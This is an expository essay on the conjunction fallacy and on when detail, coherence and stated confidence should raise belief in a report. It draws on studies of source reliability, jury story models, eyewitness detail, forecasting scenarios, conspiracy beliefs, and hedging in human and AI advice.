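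Now suppose they can report that she is a feminist bank teller. The reliable people do so 180 times. The unreliable people toss one coin for the job and another for the feminism, so they make the full report only a quarter of the time. They make 1,000 of these reports, and 45 are true.

| What the listener hears | Reports from reliable people | Reports from unreliable people | True reports | Probability that the report is true |
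| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bank teller" | 200 | 2,000 | 300 | 0.14 |
| "Feminist bank teller", if unreliable people say it a quarter of the time | 180 | 1,000 | 225 | 0.19 |
| "Feminist bank teller", if unreliable people say it half the time | 180 | 2,000 | 270 | 0.12 |

The detailed report deserves more belief than the bare one, a probability of 0.19 rather than 0.14, because it is more likely to come from someone reliable. Reliable people make 15% of the detailed reports and 9% of the bare ones.

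This doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the two figures rest on different evidence. Someone who has heard the detailed report should still think the woman is slightly more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller. Of the 1,180 detailed reports, 230 are about women who really are bank tellers, so the probability is 0.195, compared with 0.191 for a feminist bank teller.

The detail also has to be likely. With these settings, it raises belief only if it is true of more than about 61% of the bank tellers in question. Adding a further detail that is true of only one in ten feminist bank tellers would lower the figure from 0.19 to 0.04, because such an unlikely claim suggests that the source is guessing. But several likely details can raise belief a lot. If a report adds five details to "bank teller", each 90% probable given everything before it, the probability that the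 whole report is true rises to 0.66, because an unreliable source would have to toss heads six times in a row to tell that story.

### Details chosen to please

People who make up stories choose details that fit rather than picking them at random, and they may prefer the detailed version because listeners like it. The last row of the table assumes that unreliable people say "feminist bank teller" half the time, as often as they would have said "bank teller". The probability falls to 0.12, and the detailed report now deserves slightly less belief than the bare one.

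Detail therefore supports trust only if someone unreliable would have been less likely to produce it. The difference must be large enough to outweigh the chance that the detail itself could be false. In this example, the detailed story loses its advantage once unreliable people tell it more than about 43% of the time.

A source can also be worse than random. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a later model by Olsson and Angere in which a source can be "anti-reliable", meaning that its report is evidence against what it asserts. Their example is a used-car dealer who says that one vehicle is better than another. A listener who suspects the dealer of pushing the worse car should not be reassured by a long description of its service history unless the description can be checked.

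### Whether liars give less detail

One might expect lies to be less detailed than true accounts, because liars have to invent details and keep track of what they have said, while honest people can draw on memory. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere and colleagues (2023) ran nine studies in which people judged true and false accounts, including handwritten statements and live interviews. People told to judge only by how detailed an account was did consistently better than chance, while those who could use any clue they liked did no better than chance.

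Detail can be a useful sign of honesty, but a liar who knows that listeners are looking for it can add some. The psychologists Galit Nahari and Aldert Vrij therefore look for details that an investigator could check, such as a phone call or a meeting with a named person. Liars have a reason to avoid such details, because a check could expose the lie.

In *The verifiability approach* (2014), Nahari, Vrij and Ronald Fisher tested what happens when liars know about the method. They collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, after warning half of them that an investigator would look at whether their statements could be checked. The warning led the innocent people, but not the liars, to include more checkable details, which made the two groups easier to tell apart.

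The warning worked because it made giving details risky only for the liars. Detail should be weaker evidence when nobody is likely to check it. Suppose the person accusing the bookkeeper says that the bookkeeper paid the landlord on Friday morning. This is a risk if the owner might ring the landlord, but not if the owner will just listen and decide. Checking may not expose a careful liar, who can surround one false claim with true details. The landlord may confirm the arrears and the payment even though the bookkeeper is innocent.

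### Many details from one speaker

When several people's reports fit together, they can be convincing even if none of them is very trustworthy. But this works only if the reports are independent, as Olsson (2002) explains in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*

Suppose several people each say that the same woman is a bank teller, and each has an even chance of being reliable or of answering by coin toss. Such a person is three times as likely to say she is a bank teller if she is one as if she isn't (0.75 against 0.25). After one report, the probability that she is a bank teller is 0.14, as before. After two independent reports it is 0.32, and after three it is 0.59. If the second and third people are only repeating the first, it stays at 0.14.

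Olsson defines independence by what directly influences each report. In one of his examples, Helen says that Robert, a robbery suspect, has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Their reports are independent if Helen's depends directly only on whether he has a gun and Peter's only on whether he is a criminal. The two facts can still be related, so Peter's report may make us expect Helen's, because criminals are more likely to have guns. Helen would spoil the evidence if hearing Peter's report led her to say that Robert has a gun. A little influence of this kind only weakens the support that the reports give each other.

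The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the same point in 1946 about invented stories. A novelist can make every part of a novel fit together, but that is no evidence that the events happened. If it were, Lewis observed, unreliable witnesses would serve the truth by getting together to make their stories agree. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann likewise describe coherence as a property that increases our confidence in information when its sources are independent and partially reliable.

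The details of one speaker's story, like those of the bookkeeper's accuser, aren't independent in this sense. In the example of the 8,000 people, each of a speaker's details added evidence only because an unreliable speaker tossed a separate coin for each one. Someone who makes up a whole story at once makes one choice rather than six, so the fit between its parts is no evidence that it is true.

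### Whether people in the experiments were judging the source

The model shows that trusting a detailed report can be rational, but it doesn't show that people do this in the Linda problem. Cevolani and colleagues report the obvious objection that the problem never mentions any sources. The objection is stronger for the medical problems, because the model applies there only if the doctors imagined two forecasters, one predicting partial paralysis and the other predicting partial paralysis with shortness of breath.

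A possible reply is that the experimenter is the source. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, point out that psychologists often deceive the people they study, so participants can reasonably treat them as less than fully reliable. But this does little to justify the answers of people who ranked the two statements side by side. Both statements came from the same experimenter on the same sheet, so participants had no reason to trust one more than the other.

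Jarvstad and Hahn also tested the model. If people judge the source, adding a likely third claim to a conjunction should make the fallacy more common, and adding an unlikely one should make it rarer. They gave 60 students at Cardiff University the sketch of Bill, the lifeless accountant, and said, "You are told one of the following". The students rated how much they would believe each statement, from 0 to 100. One group of 20 rated a conjunction of a likely and an unlikely claim. The second group's conjunction included another likely claim, and the third group's included another unlikely one, that Bill surfs for a hobby.

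The fallacy rate was 60% with two claims, 60% with the extra likely claim and 45% with the extra unlikely one. These differences were not statistically significant, but the test was weak because the groups were small and the students didn't rate the supposedly likely extra claim clearly above 50.

The model did poorly in other ways too. Jarvstad and Hahn used the students' ratings of the separate claims to predict which students would commit the fallacy. Bovens and Hartmann's model was right for 50% of the students and simple averaging for 62%, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. More seriously, when applied to the average ratings for the two-claim version, the model predicted that students would rate the conjunction below its unlikely part, but they rated it higher. Jarvstad and Hahn assumed that every student had the same initial trust in the source, which may explain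 some of these errors.

Jarvstad and Hahn's later paper is harder to explain away. *Source reliability and the conjunction fallacy* (2011) tested the further prediction that the fallacy should be more common when the statements come from reliable sources, and found that it wasn't. But in another experiment, people judged a source's reliability by how likely its statements were, much as the model predicts.

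Collins and colleagues found the same habit. In one scenario, a clinical nurse specialist recommends either plenty to drink or valium for a severe cough. Across their experiments, people trusted a source more after an expected claim and less after an unexpected one, and more trusted sources had more influence on what they believed. So people make the inference that Bovens and Hartmann describe, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the conjunction fallacy. Hartmann now appears to agree, because Trpin and Hartmann treat the fallacy as a real error.

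This habit can also mislead people, because it leads them to trust whoever tells them what they already expect. A listener with false beliefs will trust someone who repeats them, and a dishonest speaker could presumably build trust with a few safe claims before making a false one.

Cevolani and colleagues defend the longer description differently. They suggest that "feminist bank teller" may be closer to the whole truth about Linda, even though it is less likely to be completely true. In their scoring system, a description gains points for each true claim and loses them for each false one. If true and false claims count equally, adding a claim improves the expected score whenever it is more likely to be true than false, as Linda's feminism surely is. This is a good reason to prefer the longer description as a sketch of Linda. But an account that is right about the rent and wrong about the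 theft would be of little use to the shop owner, who needs to know whether the bookkeeper took the money.

### When the question itself gives information

People can learn from a question, just as they can from a report. Some forecasters estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the United States would break off diplomatic relations. An invasion might not have occurred to them before they read the question, and they could reasonably have assumed that nobody would ask about one unless it was a real possibility. The forecasters who judged only the diplomatic break did not have that hint. On this view, the two groups' averages rest on different information, as do the two figures for the bank teller.

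*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) argues that people judge how likely an outcome is by how much it would surprise them, because in everyday life they expect to learn from whatever happens and know that others may have information they lack. If Linda turned out to be a bank teller, we might have to change our whole picture of her, but if she were also a feminist, we could keep most of it. The paper concludes that the conjunction rule doesn't apply to such judgments.

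They tested this by trying to remove the expectation of learning. They gave each of 191 computer science students one of two versions of the Linda problem. One described her as a person, and 64% of its readers chose the feminist bank teller. In the other, programmers search a social media database for a 31-year-old single woman called Linda with a philosophy degree and an IQ above 130, and the search happens to return one record. Only 39% of its readers thought the record was more likely to list her as a feminist bank teller than as a bank teller.

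In a second experiment, 157 students bet on two rolls of a simulated die with four green faces and two red ones. They could bet that the second roll would be red, or that the first would be green and the second red. At first 61% chose the green-then-red bet, but after 30 rounds only 29% did.

These results show that wording and experience matter, but they don't show that the earlier answers were correct. The database version may have helped because it made students think of a set of records, much as asking for counts does. With the die, the chance that the second roll is red is one in three, and the chance of green and then red is two in nine. Whatever the students expected to learn, the bet on green and then red could win only if the bet on red won too, and the best performers earned extra course marks. A preference that fades as people see the results looks more like a mistake they are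 correcting. Maguire and colleagues are probably right that people often judge by surprise, but surprise is a different quantity from probability, so it is no exception to the conjunction rule.

The simpler point about the forecasters is more convincing, but the two groups' estimates can't both be accurate, because the risk of a diplomatic break was the same whether or not anyone had mentioned Poland. The first group's estimate was too low, the second's was too high, or both. If the invasion was a real danger that the first group had overlooked, the detail helped the second group.

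But the hint's value as evidence depends on why it was given. If someone asks about an invasion because they have seen signs of one, the question is evidence that it may happen. Tversky and Kahneman wrote their questions to test whether a vivid cause would raise people's estimates, so they could have named an invasion whether or not one was likely.

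## Detailed stories in courtrooms and forecasts

Most of the experiments described so far added one detail to one statement. Jurors in a trial, by contrast, hear days of testimony in a jumbled order, with important events missing, and then choose between two accounts. A detail can fill a gap in one side's account or make its witness seem more observant than the other side's.

### How jurors turn evidence into a story

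The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how people called for jury duty decide realistic criminal cases. Their conclusion, known as the story model, is that jurors turn the evidence into a story and then judge the story, rather than weighing each piece of evidence separately and adding up the results. Their paper *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* divides this process into three stages.

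Jurors first build the story from the testimony, what they know about similar events, and their expectations of what a complete story contains. They expect an event that starts the story, a person with a goal, actions that serve the goal, and consequences. A juror may build several stories but usually settles on one.

Next, jurors learn what verdicts are available. The judge's instructions list the requirements for each verdict, covering who did what, in what circumstances and in what state of mind. Finally, jurors look for the verdict that best matches their story. If the defendant claims self-defence, for example, they may have to decide whether being "pinned against a wall" counts as being "unable to escape".

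A juror's confidence depends partly on how well the story matches the verdict, and partly on three features of the story:

- coverage, or how much of the evidence it explains
- coherence, which for Hastie and Pennington includes whether the story is complete, consistent and plausible
- uniqueness, or whether it is the only coherent story the juror can think of.

Coverage and uniqueness are sensible grounds for confidence, since a story deserves more belief if it explains the evidence and has no good rival. Completeness is more troublesome, because a juror will notice if nobody knows the defendant's motive, and a guess will fill the gap. Tversky and Kahneman's attorney makes a story more complete with such guesses, but also less probable.

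Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors give too much weight to whether a story is consistent and plausible, and too little to how trustworthy the witnesses are and how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion. Jurors also have typical stories in mind for categories of crime. Many think of kidnapping as taking a child from its parents and sending a ransom note. When a case meets the legal definition but doesn't resemble this story, they are less likely to convict.

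Legal training may help a little. Hastie and Pennington watched four trial judges respond to two of the cases they had given to jurors. The judges built stories too, but spent much more time on whether the witnesses were credible and what the evidence proved. Four judges are too few to say how common this is.

### The same evidence in two orders

People could also reach a verdict first and make up a story afterwards to justify it. OnFiction's *Juries and stories* (2011) describes a 1988 experiment by Pennington and Hastie in which people read the evidence, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Participants tended to recognise statements that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including some that had never been in evidence. But because the test came after the verdict, it couldn't establish whether the story or the verdict had come first.

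In a second experiment, Pennington and Hastie therefore kept the evidence the same and changed how easily people could make a story out of it. They had 130 students listen, alone, to a recording of a murder trial. Each side's evidence came either in story order, following the events as they had happened, or in witness order, following the sequence in which witnesses had testified at the original trial. These are the percentages who voted guilty:

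| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of the students convicted, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. With about 32 students in each group, each percentage could easily be off by 15 points, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points. When both sides used the same order, it made little difference whether they used story order or witness order, so an easily followed story seems to help mainly when the other side doesn't have one.

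Hearing the evidence in story order made it easier for the students to see how one event led to another, but gave them no extra facts. Adding a motive or a cause also helps listeners connect events, but it introduces a new claim, which may be false.

Pennington and Hastie's later experiments suggest that people reason differently depending on whether they judge a case once or repeatedly. When people made a single judgment at the end of a case, the story model described their reasoning well. When they gave a judgment after each block of evidence, they seemed to start from their previous opinion and adjust it up or down. Asking for a judgment at each step may therefore weaken the influence of the whole story. Unlike real jurors, the students in these experiments didn't discuss the case with anyone.

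### Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi

A detail can make a story more persuasive even when it is irrelevant. The psychologists Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus called this "trivial persuasion". In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell summarises two experiments that the pair published in 1989. In the first, the prosecution's eyewitness described items that a customer had dropped in a shop before the crime. The items had nothing to do with the crime, but describing them in detail still affected how guilty people thought the defendant was.

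In the second experiment, college students read about a case where the prosecution's eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit and the defence's eyewitness said it was someone else. The defence's witness remembered the culprit dropping "a few store items" in some versions and "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi" in others. If nobody asked the prosecution's witness about these items, the extra detail had no statistically significant effect. But when the prosecution's witness admitted that she couldn't remember them, 47% of the students voted guilty if the defence's witness was vague, and only 6% did if the defence's witness named the sweets and the drink.

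The students also thought that the more detailed defence witness had a better memory for the culprit's face. That is why mentioning a can of Diet Pepsi could help, although it gives nobody a motive and explains nothing about the crime. Most theories of the conjunction fallacy predict that a detail like this, or like the bookkeeper's umbrella, will help less than one like the unpaid rent. The students seem to have treated the detail as a clue to how well the witness had been paying attention. They didn't break the conjunction rule either, because they were judging the defendant's guilt and not the probability that every word of the testimony was true.

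A 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, which Bell also describes, suggests that the students had it backwards when they took memory for small details as a sign of memory for faces. People who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less well than those who picked the wrong person, perhaps because someone studying a face has less attention to spare for what is in the person's hands.

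Other experiments suggest that listeners compare how much detail each side gives. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, had people read conflicting accounts from the plaintiff and the defendant about a car that hit a pedestrian. The relative amount of detail affected both how credible each side seemed and how people divided the blame. Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, presented 283 students with a convenience store robbery case in which two eyewitnesses disagreed. A witness who gave details made a better impression if the other gave none, whether or not the details were typical of such a store. Detail presumably helps a witness much less when the opposing witness is equally specific.

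The effect isn't reliable. Bell reports that in four studies he published with Jones in 1994, minor details had no statistically significant effect on how honest people thought a speaker was. The other experiments concerned guilt, memory and general credibility, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A listener can believe a witness has an excellent memory without concluding that the witness is honest.

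### Winning on every point with a case that is probably false

The conjunction problem also arises in court, because a plaintiff in a civil case usually has to prove several things, such as that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. In *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, Di Bello (2019) imagines two independent claims, each with a probability of 70%. Each meets the usual civil standard of being more likely than not, but the probability that both are true is only 49%. A third independent claim at 70% would lower it to 34%. If the plaintiff only has to prove each claim separately, a court can find for the plaintiff even when at least one of the claims is probably false.

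Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, argue that this rarely happens, because the parts of a legal claim usually depend on one another. In Di Bello's example, the whole case would just pass 50% if the truth of the first claim raised the probability of the second only slightly, from 70% to 72%. Schwartz and Sober also think jury instructions allow jurors to judge the whole claim first and then use the individual parts as a check.

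The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo propose a bigger change. They think courts compare whole explanations, a view they call relative plausibility and defend in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (Pardo and Allen, 2018). The plaintiff offers an account that, if true, would establish everything the law requires, and wins if it is more plausible than the defendant's account. Nobody needs to give each part a probability and multiply them. Criminal cases have a stricter test. In *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility*, Allen (2023) explains that there is reasonable doubt if the prosecution has no plausible explanation, or if the defendant has a plausible one, even if it is less plausible than the prosecution's.

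Comparing whole explanations would have avoided the mistake in the case of the girl's oxygen supply, because the most probable of the three was that nobody had turned it off.

But the comparison depends on how specific each side has to be. If the plaintiff's two independent claims are again each 70% likely, the plaintiff's full account has a probability of 49%. If the defendant says, "I was careless, but that isn't what caused the injury," that account has a probability of 21%, and the defendant loses. If the defendant says only that at least one of the plaintiff's two claims is false, the probability is 51%, and the defendant should win. The second defence is more than twice as likely to be true, but it barely tells a story, and a juror who wants a complete account may find it evasive.

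Allen and Pardo would let a plaintiff whose account has a 40% probability beat a defendant whose account has 20%, since the plaintiff's is twice as likely to be true. Schwartz and Sober reply that they have no evidence that jurors consciously set aside the remaining 40%. Jurors might ignore it or fill it with guesses, as the story model suggests they do with gaps. In many cases, a defendant can also dispute the cause of an injury without having to propose another. Wittlin, in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, argues that relative plausibility also has a conjunction problem, but not one that seriously threatens accuracy.

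Di Bello thinks the two approaches can agree, because Allen and Pardo accept that the more plausible account should also be the more probable one. Di Bello adds that a large divergence between plausibility and probability would count against Allen and Pardo's theory. The experiments on the conjunction fallacy show that the two can diverge if plausibility means how believable an account seems, since a less probable account can seem more believable. Schwartz and Sober raise the same difficulty by asking whether X and Y together can be more plausible than X alone.

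Two of Allen and Pardo's criteria for a good explanation, simplicity and few unlikely assumptions, count against a story with many guesses in it. But another criterion is the absence of gaps, which gives lawyers a reason to guess. Jurors who care more about gaps than about assumptions will prefer the attorney's embellished version.

### Imagining the future in detail

Tversky and Kahneman compare the attorney to a political analyst, who can improve a scenario by adding plausible causes and typical consequences. They quote Pooh-Bah in the comic opera *The Mikado* on details that lend "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative". Some consultants use such scenarios to make clients less sure of the future they expect. The clients imagine several different futures and work out what would lead to each one.

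The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this method on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. Jason Collins describes one exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, experts estimated the chances that Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. When they then considered more specific scenarios, with different combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

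Such a total is impossible if only one of the scenarios can come true. Tetlock's explanation, quoted in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, is that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", which makes it hard to keep all the other possibilities in mind. Support theory also predicts such totals, because naming a way for something to happen makes it seem better supported. His result is in one respect more damaging than the one about Poland, because the same experts gave estimates that couldn't all be right, whereas the Poland study compared two groups of forecasters.

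The experts who usually forecast better did worst. Tetlock calls them foxes because they draw on many small ideas. He calls experts who apply one big theory to everything hedgehogs. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09. Their willingness to consider unfamiliar possibilities normally helps them, but here it led them to take too many stories seriously. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss any scenario that didn't fit their theory.

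Tetlock then had the experts adjust their probabilities to add up to 100%, but this didn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 30% chance that Canada breaks up and a 70% chance that it doesn't. After considering vivid scenarios, the expert gives probabilities that total 90% for the various kinds of breakup and 68% for the various ways of staying together. Scaling these down to a total of 100% gives a 57% chance of a breakup, nearly twice the original figure. An expert who has imagined more ways for Canada to break up than to stay together will still think a breakup more likely.

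After adjusting their numbers, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. But this is weaker evidence than the impossible totals. Canada stayed together, but 49.4% of Quebec's voters chose sovereignty in 1995, so an expert who came to think a breakup quite likely wasn't being foolish. Scenarios can also remind people of real dangers they had overlooked. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock and his colleagues still taught some forecasters to imagine more futures, but also warned them against giving probabilities that added up to more than 1.

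### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories often turn unrelated events into one story. In film of President Kennedy's assassination, a man opens an umbrella moments before the shots, and some theorists believe he was signalling to the killers. *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy* (Brotherton and French, 2014) uses this example to explain why people who like such theories might also be prone to the fallacy. An imagined link between two events can make it seem more likely that both happened.

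They tested 91 members of the public in London and then 95 undergraduates. One problem was about Josh, an inventor close to perfecting a device that would make any car 500% more fuel-efficient. People rated the chances that the heads of several petrol companies meet to discuss the invention, that Josh is found dead before patenting it, and that both things happen. Readers of the third statement can easily imagine a murder, although it doesn't mention one. In both studies, people with stronger conspiracy beliefs committed the fallacy more often. They also did so in problems about ordinary events, such as whether it is a warm day and people are sitting in a pub's beer garden.

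A larger study, *The association between the belief in coronavirus conspiracy theories* (Wabnegger, Gremsl and Schienle, 2021), found a narrower pattern. The 500 participants read short scenarios about coronavirus conspiracies, miraculous healings and everyday situations, and estimated the probability of a single event and of two events together. Conspiracy believers made more errors only in the coronavirus scenarios, and religious people only in those about miracles.

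In one of the coronavirus scenarios in *Conspiracy theorists and religious people* (Ellwood, 2021), the single claim was that the Bill Gates Foundation wants a high vaccination rate, and the longer one added that it hopes to get richer this way. The addition supplies a motive, like the motive for killing an employee in the problem about Mr P. Ellwood also reports that 74% of the participants made at least one error across the 18 scenarios. If errors were independent and equally likely in each scenario, an error rate of only about 7% per scenario would produce that figure.

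Wabnegger and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish whether such errors lead people to believe in conspiracies or the beliefs lead to the errors. The second explanation doesn't require believers to be worse at reasoning. Suppose a believer and a sceptic both think it 80% likely that the foundation wants a high vaccination rate. If the foundation does want this, the believer thinks it 95% likely that the foundation is after money, and the sceptic thinks it 5% likely. The believer should then give the two claims together a probability of 76%, and the sceptic 4%. If both make random errors of a few percentage points, the believer will sometimes rate the conjunction above 80%, while the sceptic almost never will.

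This could explain why believers made more errors only about subjects that matched their beliefs. It can't so easily explain the errors about the beer garden, because expecting people to sit outside on a warm day doesn't depend on believing in conspiracies.

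## How judges treat hedged and confident answers

In the trial with the Milk Duds and the Diet Pepsi, the prosecution's case suffered when its eyewitness admitted she couldn't remember items the other witness could name. Honest people often have to give answers like hers because they don't know everything that happened.

An honest answer can fall short in several ways. It may lack specificity, which is how much it rules out. It may lack stated confidence, because the speaker includes a hedge, meaning wording such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" that marks a claim as uncertain. Or it may lack a complete explanation, leaving open how or why something happened. Here are four answers to the question of what became of the £600 missing from the shop:

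| Answer | Specific? | Confident? | Complete? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Someone on the staff took it. There's no doubt about that." | No | Yes | No |
| "I'm not sure, but the owner may have banked it on Wednesday." | Yes | No | No |
| "The bookkeeper was abroad all week. I don't know where the money went." | Yes | Yes, about the bookkeeper | No |
| "The bookkeeper probably took it on Thursday, with a copied key, to pay the rent." | Yes | No | Yes |

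The answer about the bank is true, but it sounds weaker than the one that blames the staff. Adding "there's no doubt" doesn't make an answer less probable, as an extra detail would, because it adds no claim about the money. But confidence, like detail, is a reason to trust an answer only if people who don't know the answer are less likely to show it.

### Confidence before and after a mistake comes to light

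Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the adviser's stated confidence roughly matched how often the forecasts came true, while the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and an adviser's confidence affected how much they thought the adviser knew. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic.

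The task may have exaggerated the effect. A stock either rises or it doesn't, so an adviser who says 90% for one stock and 10% for another seems to separate them more clearly than one who says 60% and 40%. Students may have liked the clear distinction as well as the confidence.

Tenney and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2007 and 2008, using made-up eyewitness testimony. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), an error in these studies badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did less harm to a witness who had been less sure. Tenney and colleagues suggest that people presume a speaker's confidence is justified until they can compare it with the speaker's record.

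Sah and colleagues suspected that the two sets of results differed because Tenney's participants could easily see when a witness was wrong. To test this, they had people guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then named a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be right. Confident advisers claimed a 95% chance of being right on average, and unconfident ones claimed 30%. Each adviser, confident or not, was either right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five.

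In their second study, with 377 participants, some people learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, and others never did. These are the average credibility ratings, where higher is better:

| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The adviser was right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |
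| Nothing about the adviser's accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence made a wrong adviser less credible once people knew about the errors. It made little difference when they knew the adviser was right, although in the first study, with 184 participants, accurate advisers lost some credibility by sounding unsure. When people learned nothing about accuracy, they found confident advisers more credible.

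Sah and colleagues also measured persuasion by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's. Without feedback, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, whether or not the advice was right. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds and then heard 170 would end up at about 169 with a confident adviser and 162 with an unconfident one. With free feedback, people followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, and confidence made no significant difference.

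It is reasonable to give less weight to an adviser who claims to be only 30% sure. But anyone can claim to be 95% sure, and the claim also discourages people from checking. A third group could give up a ticket in the prize draw to find out how accurate the advice was. Over five photographs, people with unconfident advisers did this 1.58 times on average, and people with confident advisers 0.63 times. So the advisers who most needed checking, those who were confident and wrong, were checked less often than those who admitted their doubts.

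### Ranges, probabilities and "I'm not sure"

People who rate an unsure adviser poorly may dislike the adviser's manner or the uncertainty in the advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones, but they didn't object to advice that gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or that called one event "more likely" than another.

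According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants rated uncertain advice of this kind at least as highly as certain advice. However, they disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people choose between an adviser's forecast and their own. Some of the advice came with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true figure with a stated probability. In all but one of those studies, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it had an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

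A numerical range and a vague hedge can express the same doubt in different ways. Suppose an adviser's best guess is that a shop will sell 1,000 umbrellas next year. The adviser could say "I'm not sure, but I'd say 1,000," which keeps the exact figure but expresses less confidence, or could confidently give a less specific answer, "between 800 and 1,200." With the range, the shop also knows how large an error to prepare for and can later check whether sales fell inside it. "I'm not sure" expresses the adviser's doubt without indicating how large the error is likely to be.

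People also disagree about what a vague hedge means. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to read AI answers containing expressions of confidence, from very weak to very strong. For each answer, participants gave the lowest and highest probability that the wording seemed to convey. In English the gap between the two averaged 23 percentage points, and some people's ranges for the same answer didn't overlap. Interpretations also varied by language. For example, Italian and Hindi speakers took the weakest expressions to convey more confidence than English speakers did.

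*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. It also finds that advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert with lower average confidence if their confidence varies more from one prediction to the next. This makes sense because someone who is sure of some predictions and doubtful about others seems to know which ones are hard.

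### Hedges in AI answers

In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared confident AI answers with ones that used hedges such as "I'm not sure". According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept an answer. That helps users only if the additional answers they reject are more often wrong than right.

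Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that longer explanations also made users more confident in AI answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A longer explanation looks more complete, whether or not the added sentences help show that the answer is correct.

In September 2026 Poelitz and colleagues reported an experiment on where the hedges fall. They showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a human tells an AI model which puzzle piece to place, without being able to see the board. The model had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants read its message after each move and said whether they would accept the move or step in. Different groups saw different versions of the messages:

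| Version of the AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model itself was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

The original messages gave people no way to tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped a good deal, although the AI model sounded equally confident with or without it (about 86 out of 100). People could compare the description with the instruction and notice that the piece was the wrong one, so in this case the added detail made false claims less believable.

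For the version with hedges on wrong moves, the researchers used their own knowledge of which moves were wrong to add hedges to 36 wrong moves and no right ones. Acceptance of those 36 moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedges. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

An AI model can't place its hedges this well, because it can't identify which of its moves are wrong. In the last version, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its answers were spread over many pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. So 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, which means the hedges were placed hardly better than at random.

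On the 13 right moves with hedges, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers didn't test whether this drop could be due to chance. Across all the right moves, acceptance fell by 18 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.09). The drop on the wrong moves with hedges, from 57% to 41%, wasn't significant either. However, people were significantly better at telling right moves from wrong ones when the researchers chose where to place the hedges than when the model's own uncertainty determined their placement.

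Other 2026 studies also give reasons to doubt that models hedge in the right places. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the statement. They then calculated the model's average confidence for each hedge it used.

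The confidence behind a given hedge changed from one set of questions to another, which is harder for a listener to learn than an unusual but consistent use of "perhaps". For GPT-5, predicting its confidence from its hedges gave an average error of 0.11 on questions of the same kind and 0.26 on a different kind. Within one set, different hedges also stood for rather similar levels of confidence, so a reader could learn little from a model's choice between "possibly" and "probably".

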